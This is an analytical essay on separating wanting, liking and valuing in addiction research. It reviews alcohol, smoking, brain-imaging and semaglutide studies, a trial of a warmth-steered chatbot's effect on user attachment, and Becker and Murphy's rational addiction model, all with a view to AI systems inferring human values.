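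Opponent-process theory fits these results less well than incentive-sensitization theory does. It predicts that pleasure should shrink as addiction develops, but there was no sign of this after ten years. Its defenders can answer that a decade is too short, or that the change occurs only in people with severe withdrawal. Of the 39 drinkers with the disorder, 20 had a mild form and only nine a severe one. Defenders of incentive-sensitization can similarly argue that because participants were at least 21 at the start, the heavy drinkers may already have sensitized. *Assessing real time positive subjective effects of alcohol*, a later study, notes that the evidence for all sides is limited to fixed doses in a laboratory. Participants drank what the researchers gave them and never had to choose between another drink and something else.

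These drinkers pursue alcohol and give it high liking ratings, but an AI could not safely infer from this that they value it. In the group with the disorder, 49% had sought help or advice about their drinking or seriously considered getting help, compared with 8% of the others. An AI that treated enjoyment as the sign of value would go on serving drinks to people who were thinking about how to stop.

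### Wanting a drink and expecting to enjoy it

The Chicago project's question about wanting shows how hard wanting is to measure by asking. Someone asked whether they would like more might consult an urge, which is close to wanting in the sense of incentive salience. They might instead predict how pleasant another drink would be, which is a judgement about future pleasure, or consider whether more alcohol is a good idea that afternoon, which is a judgement of value.

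Pool, Sennwald and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, reviewed how researchers measure wanting and liking in people, because human experiments had produced contradictory results. Most studies used measures that matched the concepts from animal research, but many others measured wanting in much the same way as liking. Pool and colleagues suspect the confusion comes mainly from expected pleasantness, or how much a person thinks they will enjoy something. Expected pleasantness underlies ordinary, conscious desires, but it differs from both the pleasure itself and the pull of a cue for something the body currently needs, such as salt for the sodium-depleted rats.

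Confusing wanting with expected pleasantness can lead researchers to miss a difference between wanting and liking, or to see one that isn't there. Suppose a researcher asks Bob how much he wants a cigarette, and he answers by predicting how much he will enjoy it. If his prediction is accurate, his "wanting" score will match his later enjoyment, and the researcher will conclude that wanting and liking go together. If he enjoys it less than he predicted, the researcher may mistake a bad forecast for excessive wanting. The two problems call for different help. Somebody who overestimates how good a cigarette will be might benefit from a reminder of how the last one felt. According to incentive-sensitization theory, a reminder would do little for somebody who feels a strong pull to smoke and already knows that the cigarette will be dull.

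Asking about each thing separately and at the right time can reduce the confusion. *Ketamine can reduce harmful drinking by pharmacologically rewriting drinking memories* describes an experiment that did this. With a beer in front of them, drinkers rated their urge to drink it and how much they expected to enjoy it. After drinking it, they rated how much they had enjoyed it and their urge to have more. They repeated this nine days later. In between, one group recalled their memories of drinking and received ketamine, a treatment meant to weaken those memories.

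All four ratings fell in that group, and none fell significantly in the control groups. The researchers measured the size of each change with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a change accounts for once other effects have been set aside. It was 0.185 for the urge to drink the beer, 0.189 for expected enjoyment and 0.091 for actual enjoyment. By this measure, the reported urge changed about as much as expected enjoyment and about twice as much as actual enjoyment. This is consistent with Pool and colleagues' suspicion that people partly rate their urges by predicting their pleasure, but it doesn't confirm it, because we would expect the same pattern from a treatment that weakened both.

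Pool and colleagues suggest that better measures should separate expected pleasantness from the response to a cue that is relevant to the person's current state. For example, a researcher might show smokers a cigarette cue just after they have smoked and again when they have not smoked recently, and measure how strongly they respond each time. The researcher would also ask how much pleasure they expect from smoking and, afterwards, how much they got. If the response to the cue rose while the expected pleasure stayed the same, that would be good evidence of wanting, but it would not show whether the smokers think smoking should be part of their lives.

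### Measures that do not rely on asking

If people cannot report their wanting accurately, researchers can try to measure it without asking them. *Implicit measures of "wanting" and "liking" in humans*, a review of such attempts, describes behavioural tests as widely used and promising. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. In one version, smokers might press the same key for cigarettes and the phrase "I want" in one round, and the same key for cigarettes and "I do not want" in the next. A smoker who is faster in the first round presumably associates cigarettes more strongly with wanting. To measure liking, researchers replace the phrases with "I like" and "I do not like".

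An obvious weakness of the test is that its phrases bring back the ordinary meaning of "want". A smoker may quickly pair cigarettes with "I want" because he feels a pull at that moment, or because he has said those words about cigarettes for thirty years. Time pressure makes it harder to give a considered answer, but it does not determine which association the test measures.

These tests also have a problem of reliability, which is the extent to which the same people would get the same scores if they took the test again. The score is a difference between two reaction times, and differences are often much less reliable than the times themselves. If both times vary equally between people, each has reliability r, and the correlation between them is c, then

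reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose that each reaction time has a reliability of 0.9, and that the two correlate at 0.8 because people who are fast in one round are also fast in the other. The reliability of the difference is then (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of the variation in the difference scores is noise. This happens because subtracting removes people's general speed, which accounts for most of the consistent differences between them, but leaves the random error in place.

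Measurement noise largely averages out in a study of two hundred smokers, but an assistant deciding what to do for Bob can't average his score with other people's. If he scores 10 points above the mean on a test with a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of his true score is only 5 points above the mean, with a wide margin of error. Testing him many times could reduce the noise, but he would get better with practice and soon work out what the test was for.

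Other tests measure how strongly a cue draws attention, which is closer to the definition of wanting. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes a human version of the experiments in which some rats approach a cue while others go to where the food will appear. A pattern at the top of a screen signals that a coin will appear somewhere else. Some people look longer at the pattern, and others at the place where the coin will be. In a related task, people search for a target on a display that also contains a cue for a large or small reward. Those who are drawn to reward cues take longer to respond when the cue signals a large reward.

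These tasks don't require people to describe an urge, and an eye tracker can record where a person looks before they have thought about it. But attention has causes other than wanting. Heck and colleagues report that cues with uncertain outcomes hold people's attention more strongly, even when this makes them perform worse. Wanting may explain this, as it may for the rats that preferred an unreliable food cue, and it would help explain the appeal of gambling. People may also look at an uncertain cue simply because there is more to learn about it. Another weakness of the search task is that its score is again a difference between two reaction times.

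### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Researchers have also applied the distinction to activities other than drug use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to want an AI's company more while liking it less. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. Each weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta.

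The versions differed in how much the model behaved like someone trying to form a relationship. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about "themselves" as the conversations went on. Kirk and colleagues controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it processed text. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by one of five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of them. When the researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner, the steered model barely changed, while models that relied on instructions changed a great deal.

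Random assignment determined which version each person got, whether they talked about personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. Liking was measured after every conversation, when participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. The main measure of wanting was their weekly rating of a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

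After the first session, participants found relationship-seeking ("warm") AI (λ above 0) more engaging than relationship-avoiding ("cold") AI (λ below 0) by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. People therefore tired of the warm AI, but its ratings fell by only about 3 points over the month, and about half of the change in the gap came from people getting used to the cold AI. Throughout, people preferred moderately warm versions to very warm ones.

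Sadness at parting rose in all conditions, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster when the AI was more relationship-seeking. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a desire for social interaction without matching feelings of mutual understanding.

To see how many individuals showed the pattern, the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's liking ratings and another to their sadness ratings, and sorted people by whether each line went up or down. They called falling liking with rising sadness "decoupled dependency", and 23.4% of participants showed it. That is lower than the 29.0% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since 68.2% of participants had rising sadness and 42.5% had falling liking (0.682 × 0.425 = 0.290).

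| Liking | Sadness at parting | Share found by Kirk and colleagues | Share expected if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| falling | falling | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| rising | falling | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| falling | rising | 23.4% | 29.0% |

The decoupled pattern was thus less common than it would have been if sadness and liking had changed independently, and in most people they moved together. The sorting also ignores how steep the lines are, so someone whose liking fell from 85 to 84 counts as liking the AI less. A few such people would appear in any large sample, whether or not they were becoming dependent.

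The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking AI produced one more case of the pattern for every 20 people than relationship-avoiding AI did. Together with the odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that about 26% of people with the relationship-seeking AI showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with the relationship-avoiding AI. Emotional conversations produced one more case for every 28 people than political ones did. Relationship-seeking AI combined with emotional conversations produced one more case for every 12 people than relationship-avoiding AI combined with political conversations.

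Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests for these comparisons, which count only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence. This is legitimate when the prediction is made first, but it halves the p-value. In a two-sided test, the results for relationship-seeking AI (p = 0.012) and for the combination (p = 0.004) would still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the p-value for emotional conversations would rise from 0.037 to 0.074, above that threshold. The researchers also compared how far each person's two slopes diverged, without sorting people into types. The companionship conditions produced greater divergence, with moderate standardised effects of 0.44 to 0.65.

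Much of this divergence seems to come from the liking ratings. Engagingness fell by about 0.85 points a week with the warm versions and rose by about 0.95 with the cold ones, a difference of 1.8. Sadness rose by 0.61 points a week more for each unit of λ. The warm and cold versions were 1.5 units apart on average, so sadness rose about 0.9 points a week more with the warm ones. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the novelty of a warm AI wears off than that people come to want it more.

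### Does sadness at parting measure wanting?

Kirk and colleagues define wanting as a desire to seek or continue an experience, and they use sadness at the end of the week as a stand-in for it. Some of their results support this. Sadder participants also reported a greater intention to seek companionship from AI, and this intention rose more in people who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. They were paid a fixed wage, so those who stayed to say goodbye spent extra time for no extra pay. Sadness averaged 65.6 among those who said goodbye and 35.9 among those who left at once.

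But sadness is a feeling about losing something, whereas incentive salience is a pull towards having it. People can be sad at the end of a holiday without any urge to book another, and a smoker can feel a strong pull towards a cigarette without being sad that the last one is over. If people are sad to lose something because they enjoyed it, then sadness is partly a measure of liking, which would help to explain why sadness and liking moved together in most participants. An opponent-process theorist could read the sadness as mild withdrawal. Someone might also be sad because they had found the conversations worthwhile, in which case their sadness would reflect what they value.

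The timing of the rise also counts against treating it as wanting. Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove it, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Suppose someone's sadness is 40 in each of the first three weeks and 46.4 in the last. A straight line fitted to those four points rises by 1.92 points a week, the same as the average in the trial. Yet this person was only a little sadder when the conversations ended for good than when they stopped for the weekend, and had not gradually come to want anything. Sadness about parting would occur with both warm and cold AI, so it cannot explain the whole difference between them. But people may well be sadder to part from a friendly companion than from a formal one, and that doesn't require any growth in wanting either.

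Saying goodbye is the only thing participants did in the trial that required some sacrifice, and it gives weaker support. In the four-week study, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% in a separate study of people who had talked with the AI only once. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Within the four-week study, people with relationship-seeking AI were not significantly more likely on average to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding AI. The rate was high at the coldest setting, perhaps because people were curious about how such a formal system would respond.

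Participants in this trial had a schedule and earned a bonus for completing each week, so their attendance shows little about how much they wanted to use the AI. A trial could measure wanting more directly by letting people use the AI whenever they liked and recording how often they opened the app without a reminder, how quickly they responded to a notification, or how much tedious work they would do for five more minutes of use. Researchers could then check whether these measures rose while enjoyment fell, as Lamb and colleagues did with morphine.

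The measures of health offer only indirect evidence of whether the participants valued the conversations. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood for a while after each conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, yet expressed a stronger intention to seek companionship from AI in future. This looks like wanting without much liking, but lonely people may also have judged, on reflection, that unengaging company is better than none. A rating of how likely they are to seek companionship cannot distinguish between these explanations.

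## Brain and body measurements

Scanners and electrodes measure physical signals, such as a radioactive tracer, the oxygen in blood, or a voltage, rather than wanting, liking or valuing directly. These signals don't depend on the person's opinion, so they might avoid the confusions that come with ratings. But researchers still have to establish which mental state goes with each signal, and in people they have mostly done so by asking them to report what state they are in.

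### Dopamine release and facial muscles

Positron emission tomography (PET) can estimate how much dopamine a person's brain releases. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer, often raclopride, that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so when neurons release more of it, less tracer attaches and the signal falls. If dopamine produces wanting, as the rat experiments suggest, a fall in the signal should indicate wanting, but PET could miss brief changes. A scan can take an hour, while the extra lever pressing in rats given amphetamine lasted only as long as a thirty-second cue.

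In *Cocaine Cues and Dopamine in Dorsal Striatum* (2006), Volkow, Wang and colleagues scanned 18 people addicted to cocaine while they watched nature scenes and again while they watched people smoking cocaine. During the cocaine film, tracer binding fell in the dorsal striatum, and it fell further in people who reported more craving. It did not change significantly in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The dorsal striatum is also heavily involved in habits, so a habit theory could also explain this result.

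*Compulsive Drug Use Linked to Sensitized Ventral Striatal Dopamine Transmission*, from the same year, comes closer to separating wanting from liking. In this study of Parkinson's patients, a dose of medication released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of those who took it compulsively than in the others. Among the compulsive users, those with the largest release reported wanting the medication most, but not liking it most. Incentive-sensitization theory predicts this pattern. But the group was small, and the result depends on patients being able to tell the question about wanting from the one about liking.

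Facial electromyography is the nearest human equivalent of judging a rat's liking by watching it lick its lips. Electrodes on the skin record activity in the muscles that produce frowns and smiles, even when the movement is too slight to see. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues used it in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards* (2020). They gave 131 healthy volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, or a placebo. The volunteers then worked for food and for gentle touch.

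Both drugs reduced people's effort to get food and made their facial expressions more negative while they waited for it. Only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions once they had a reward they liked. Neither drug changed their ratings of wanting or liking. The facial muscle measurements therefore showed a difference that the ratings did not, and it resembles the one in rats that had lost their dopamine.

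The dopamine blocker affected people's facial reactions before the food arrived, so an observer who ignored the timing could mistake a change in anticipation for a change in pleasure. People also smile out of politeness. Bob's face is harder to read while he smokes, because smoking uses the muscles around his mouth.

### A marker of craving

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. Many studies of addiction choose a few brain regions in advance and compare those regions' responses to drug pictures and other pictures. *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse*, a 2018 study, did this with 76 people, including patients who had used stimulants. The patients responded more strongly than the other participants to drug pictures in three regions linked to reward, including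 the nucleus accumbens. In the accumbens, they also responded less to food pictures.

In the 2023 paper *A neuromarker for drug and food craving distinguishes drug users from non-users*, Koban, Wager and Kober used an algorithm to find a pattern of activity across the whole brain instead of choosing regions themselves. They combined three fMRI studies with 99 participants in all, including users of cocaine, alcohol and cigarettes and people who did not use drugs. In the scanner, participants looked at pictures of drugs and appetising food and rated how much they craved each one.

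The algorithm gave each small volume of the brain a weight, so that a weighted sum of activity would come as close as possible to the person's rating:

craving score = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity in the first volume, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Koban and colleagues tested the weights on participants whose data the algorithm had not used, and the scores still predicted the ratings. They named the pattern the Neurobiological Craving Signature. It includes the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. The scores also changed when participants used a mental strategy to control their craving.

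The difference between a person's scores for drug pictures and food pictures separated drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy. That is impressive for a pattern trained to predict craving rather than drug use, but it still misclassified nearly one person in five. An assistant can learn that Bob smokes from his shopping, so the marker would be useful to it only if the score revealed something about his smoking that his purchases do not.

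Koban and colleagues also trained one marker on drug craving alone and another on food craving alone, and each predicted the other kind of craving to some extent. They took this as a sign that the two cravings share brain mechanisms. An AI that infers values would need to tell them apart, because people who crave lunch are usually glad of help getting it, while many people who crave a cigarette would rather not have the craving. If both cravings produce much the same brain pattern, a marker's score may show how strong an urge is but not whether the person welcomes it.

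### Testing the marker on people in treatment

The most informative test of the marker outside the original data is by Löfberg, Harp and colleagues (2026), in *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes*. Kober co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent replication. According to the paper, by August 2025 only one other group had applied the marker to an outside set of patients with alcohol use disorder, and that group found that a ketogenic diet lowered the scores.

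Löfberg and colleagues used scans from an earlier Swedish trial of magnetic stimulation of the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. The stimulation had affected neither craving nor drinking, so they pooled the treated and untreated patients, 39 in all. In the scanner, the patients matched pictures of alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. The scores were higher for the alcoholic drinks, averaging 3.03 against 2.78. The task, scanner and pictures all differed from those in the original studies, which makes the result more convincing.

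The score explained about 29% of the variation in how much craving patients reported on the day of the scan. It also predicted their heavy drinking over the fifteen weeks of the trial, as measured by both their own reports and a blood test for alcohol use. During the twelve weeks after the scan, 19 of the 20 patients with scores above the median relapsed to heavy drinking, compared with 11 of the 19 below it.

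These results look less useful for predicting what one patient will do. Löfberg and colleagues report that at the best cut-off the score identified 66.7% of the 30 patients who relapsed and 77.8% of the nine who did not, which makes it right for 27 of 39 patients (69%). Predicting relapse for everyone would have been right for 30 (77%). A high score was still informative, since 20 of the 22 patients above the cut-off relapsed, but so did 10 of the 17 below it. The researchers also chose the cut-off using these same patients, so it may do worse with new ones.

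Löfberg and colleagues argue that the score adds information to a questionnaire, but they do not report whether adding the score improves a model that already contains reported craving, which is the comparison needed to show this. They report the reverse comparison, in which adding reported craving to a model that already contained the score brought no improvement. Reported craving did not significantly predict relapse on its own (p = 0.07), but the score's effect was no longer significant either when both were in the model. With 39 patients, neither measure is clearly better.

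*Craving Prediction From fMRI Drug Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2025) describes another attempt to predict craving, using a simpler model for a single drug. Ceceli, Huang and colleagues (2025) review two decades of brain imaging in *The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction* and write that the field still needs valid biomarkers of patients' outcomes.

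### Drugs that reduce craving

A correlation between a brain response and craving does not show that one causes the other. Treatments that change craving can provide better evidence if researchers take enough measurements before and after. The most promising recent treatments imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Doctors already prescribe one of them, semaglutide, for diabetes and obesity, and some patients have mentioned drinking less alcohol as well.

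In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 48 people to low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Before treatment and again near the end, participants came to a laboratory and received their favourite drink. They could earn money by delaying drinking for up to fifty minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Some chose not to drink, so the main analysis covers only 25 people. In that group, those on semaglutide drank less and reached lower breath alcohol levels. Among all 48, semaglutide also reduced weekly craving, which participants reported on a scale from 0 to 30.

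Semaglutide appears to reduce wanting, but some of the results do not fit that explanation. It had no detectable effect on how long people delayed drinking in exchange for money, or on whether they drank in the laboratory. At home, they had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they drank on about as many days as before. If the drug had reduced wanting, one might expect people to find it easier not to start. Hendershot and colleagues note that people on semaglutide may have slowed down earlier in the session, perhaps because they felt full. Fullness could make people want another drink less, enjoy it less, or both.

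Ratings of enjoyment would help distinguish these possibilities, but Hendershot and colleagues do not report any. A semaglutide trial could collect them with almost no extra effort, as the ketamine experiment did. If the first beer gave as much pleasure as before while the urge to have it fell, that would be good evidence that the drug acts on wanting.

Later trials have been larger or have recruited people who wanted treatment, but their published results focus on the same outcomes. *Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026) tested a higher dose for 26 weeks in people with alcohol use disorder and obesity, all of whom also received cognitive behavioural therapy. According to NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking*, 108 people enrolled and 88 finished. The main result, reported in MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals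 with alcohol use disorder, obesity*, was that the share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. Reported craving also fell further with semaglutide, and NIH includes it in a list of improvements that does not mention enjoyment.

A smaller trial tested semaglutide tablets for eight weeks in 50 adults seeking treatment. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports that heavy drinking and day-to-day craving fell, but that not all the laboratory measures changed. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) notes that the trial missed its main target and that the drug did not eliminate craving in the laboratory. The same drug may affect craving at home and craving in front of a laboratory drink differently, so a trial that measures only one can be misleading.

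Where data on enjoyment are missing, people guess. In HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), a psychiatrist commenting on the 26-week trial suggests that semaglutide reduces craving and that patients drink less because they no longer get the same pleasure. This may be right, but it combines two effects, less craving and less pleasure, that could occur separately. *Tirzepatide reduced alcohol use in three patients with alcohol-associated liver disease* reports that one patient taking tirzepatide, a related drug, said he "became gradually bored while drinking". His boredom suggests that he enjoyed drinking less, which gives the psychiatrist's explanation a little support, but this is a single remark from one patient.

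Exenatide, an older drug of the same family, is a more direct test of the imaging. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a review, reports that exenatide reduced the response to alcohol pictures in the ventral striatum and the nearby septal area, and that patients had fewer heavy drinking days, especially if they were obese. But *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that exenatide was no better than placebo at reducing heavy drinking among the patients as a whole, and Hendershot and colleagues describe the benefit in obese patients as exploratory. The drug weakened a brain response that researchers associate with craving, without a clear effect on drinking. The change may have been too small to affect drinking, or the response to pictures may have little to do with how much people drink.

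The trials also differ in their participants' goals. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down, whereas the two later trials recruited people who had asked for help. In all of them, semaglutide reduced how much people drank on drinking days. An AI that fitted a reward function to the participants' drinking in any of these trials would infer that alcohol had become less valuable to them. But for someone who already judged that they should drink less, it would be more natural to say that the drug had made it easier to act on that judgement.

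### An electrode in the nucleus accumbens

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain to treat severe illness, which lets researchers record electrical activity directly and over months. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes the research behind one such treatment. In mice, slow electrical rhythms in the nucleus accumbens grow stronger when appetite is heightened. When a device responded to these rhythms with brief bursts of stimulation, the mice binged less. A first human trial then began testing the method in people with obesity.

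*Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a review of human studies, describes recordings from three people in a trial of this kind. All three had lost control of their eating and remained obese after weight-loss surgery. In two of them, rhythms of up to 7 cycles a second were stronger during periods of severe preoccupation with food. The third was taking tirzepatide. In the second to fourth months after the operation, while the dose was rising, this patient had few episodes of severe preoccupation, and the rhythms were no stronger during them than at other times. In the fifth to seventh months, the episodes and the stronger rhythms came back, although the patient was now on the maximum dose.

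The timing is suggestive, but one patient cannot show that tirzepatide caused either change. The relapse at the highest dose means that the drug's effect wore off or that something else had produced the improvement. In the middle period, the patient still had some episodes, apparently without the stronger rhythms, so a device that relied on the rhythms would have missed them. But with so few episodes, chance could easily have hidden a difference in the rhythms.

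Preoccupation with food is closer to craving than to pleasure. The study compared preoccupied periods with others, so it does not show what the rhythms look like when someone enjoys a meal.

### One brain region, several functions

Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, known as reverse inference, is unreliable when the region has more than one function. *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a six-week trial, found that the drug reduced responses to pictures of fatty and sugary food in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The paper notes that this region helps to encode both how full a person is and how rewarding a food is, so a weaker response could mean that the food has become less attractive or that the person has had enough to eat. An earlier study of a related drug, liraglutide, found that activity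 in the same region increased after five weeks.

Bayes' rule shows how large the problem can be:

P(wanting | activity) = P(activity | wanting) × P(wanting) / P(activity)

A hypothetical brain region is active on 80% of the occasions when a person wants something strongly and on 30% of other occasions, because it also responds to surprises and pleasant tastes. If the person wants something strongly on one occasion in five, the region will be active with strong wanting on 16% of all occasions (0.8 × 0.2) and active without it on 24% (0.3 × 0.8). When an observer sees activity, the probability of strong wanting is therefore only 40% (0.16 / 0.40), even though the region responds to it reliably.

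A marker that uses the whole brain reduces this risk, because another mental state is less likely to reproduce the entire pattern than to activate one region. Löfberg and colleagues also used alcoholic and non-alcoholic pictures that people rate as equally pleasant and exciting, so general excitement probably doesn't explain the higher scores for alcohol. General excitement could explain a racing pulse, which is one difficulty for the suggestion that arousal could mark choices made under the influence of a cue. But an alcoholic patient who sees a glass of beer may also be imagining its taste or trying hard not to think about it. Koban and colleagues left it to future studies to test how well their marker separates craving from other states.

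### Markers trained on ratings

Löfberg and colleagues say that a brain marker can overcome some faults of self-reports, such as the influence of people's wish to make a good impression. This is partly true, because a patient who tells his doctor that he feels no craving does not lower his score on the marker by saying so. Some participants in the original studies will have overstated their craving and others understated it, but these errors largely cancel out when an algorithm learns from many people.

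Errors that most people share do not cancel out. If people typically answer a question about craving partly by predicting how much they would enjoy the drug, as Pool and colleagues suspect, the algorithm will learn to predict that mixture. In the simplest case, wanting and expected pleasure vary independently and contribute equally to the ratings. A marker that predicted the ratings perfectly would then correlate with wanting at only √0.5, or about 0.71. More scans would not raise that figure, because the marker would already predict the ratings perfectly.

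Addiction may make this worse. Ceceli and colleagues argue that it can impair people's awareness of their own choices, and that the degree of impairment depends on how recently they used the drug. So the people whose craving matters most to such a marker may be among the least reliable at rating it. Researchers could avoid relying on these ratings by training a marker on something else, such as how hard people work for a cigarette when a cue appears. But that would be a marker of pursuit, and strong pursuit is what made Bob's case difficult.

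### Has anyone validated a measurement against valuing?

None of these measurements has been validated against valuing. Researchers have compared them with other things:

| Measurement | What it records | Meant to track | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET with raclopride | tracer displaced by dopamine | wanting | reported craving, wanting and liking |
| Facial electromyography | activity of smiling and frowning muscles | liking | ratings, effort and the effects of blocking drugs |
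| Craving marker | pattern of blood oxygen across the brain | craving | craving ratings, drug use and relapse |
| Electrode in the nucleus accumbens | slow electrical rhythms | appetite | episodes of preoccupation with food |

Brain researchers often write about value. Ceceli and colleagues, for instance, say that drug cues take on a heightened value that overpowers other rewards. Value in this sense is a thing's power to outweigh the alternatives, and a person can regret that a drug has so much of it.

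Relapse comes closest to a test that involves valuing. The patients in the Swedish trial had sought treatment for their drinking, so those who relapsed were presumably acting against something they valued. The marker gave some indication of who would relapse. But patients with low scores had also sought treatment, so the score did not indicate how much someone valued drinking.

A proper test would need people who want and like an activity to a similar degree but value it differently, such as the disc golfer and the coffee drinker in Scott Alexander's examples. Researchers would ask each person for a considered judgement about the activity on several occasions, away from its cues, and see whether any brain measurement could distinguish the two groups. Using considered judgements as the standard for valuing would be a normative assumption. If the test succeeded, the measurement would predict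 an answer that most people could simply give. It would be more useful for people who cannot give one, but nobody could check its predictions about them.

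## Economic models of addiction and what each says the person values

Economists start with a person's choices, rather than the brain, and ask what the person would have to value to make them. They describe people by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and usually assume that people choose the available outcome with the highest number. They use this number both to explain the choice and to measure how well off the person is. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the first use decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and the second experienced utility, how good the outcome feels when it arrives. Wanting is close to decision utility, and liking to experienced utility. A theory with only one number for each outcome cannot describe someone who wants a drug much more than he likes it.

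The economic models of addiction below can all produce the behavior of a man like Bob, who smokes every day. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, each combines a reward function (what he values) with a planner (how he decides). The models differ in how much of his smoking each part explains.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, use a single number for both purposes. They claim that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational: people look ahead and follow a consistent plan, and their preferences stay the same throughout. A heavy smoker's tastes seem to have changed since his first cigarette, but Becker and Murphy describe him with one fixed utility function that depends on past consumption:

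total utility = ∫ e^(−σt) × u(y, c, S) dt

change in S per unit of time = c − δS

Here c is how much the person smokes at time t, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock that grows with each cigarette he smokes and wears off at the rate δ. The integral adds up utility over the person's life, and the factor e^(−σt) gives later moments less weight, especially if σ, the person's impatience, is large. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers utility and earnings. The full price of a cigarette is therefore its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later, and a rational smoker smokes it only if it is worth that much to him.

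Becker and Murphy call people potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. This property is adjacent complementarity, and a small example shows how it arises. Suppose that Bob lives for two years and in each year either smokes or abstains. His utility in year 2 depends on what he did in year 1:

| | Abstains in year 2 | Smokes in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
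| Abstained in year 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Smoked in year 1 | 4 | 7 |

If he abstained in year 1, smoking in year 2 lowers his utility by 1, so he abstains again. If he smoked in year 1, smoking in year 2 raises his utility by 3, so he smokes again. Past smoking makes him worse off whatever he does, since both numbers in the bottom row are lower than those above them. But it lowers his utility more if he abstains, so he gains more from the next cigarette.

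Whether Bob starts depends on year 1. In an ordinary year, he gets 10 if he abstains and 12 if he smokes. He foresees that abstaining in both years gives a total of 20 and smoking in both gives 19, so he never starts. Now suppose he loses his job, and in year 1 he gets only 2 if he abstains and 6 if he smokes. Abstaining in both years then gives 12 and smoking in both gives 13, so he smokes.

By year 2 Bob has found another job, but he is less happy than if he had never smoked, with a utility of 7 instead of 10. If he stopped, it would fall to 4. Even so, no other plan would have given him a higher total. Becker and Murphy argue along these lines against critics who said that the theory implies happy addicts, when real ones are often depressed. They say that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that keeping the drug from them would make things worse. This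 explains why addicts can be unhappy, but not why many smokers regret their choice, since Bob has no reason to think that he chose wrongly in year 1.

With more than two periods, a rise in the worth of smoking is not enough to make someone potentially addicted, because each cigarette also adds to the harm of later ones. For a quadratic utility function, Becker and Murphy show that adjacent complementarity requires

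(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

where α_cS is how much a larger stock raises the worth of an extra cigarette, and −α_SS is how quickly the harm from adding to the stock grows as the stock gets larger. Suppose that these are 1 and 0.5, and that δ is 0.2. For a patient person with a σ of 0.05, the left side is 0.45, which is too small. For an impatient person with a σ of 0.15 it is 0.55, so he is potentially addicted, although he and the patient person are alike in everything else. The condition does not mention harm or any wish to stop, and Becker and Murphy apply it to jogging, music and religion as well.

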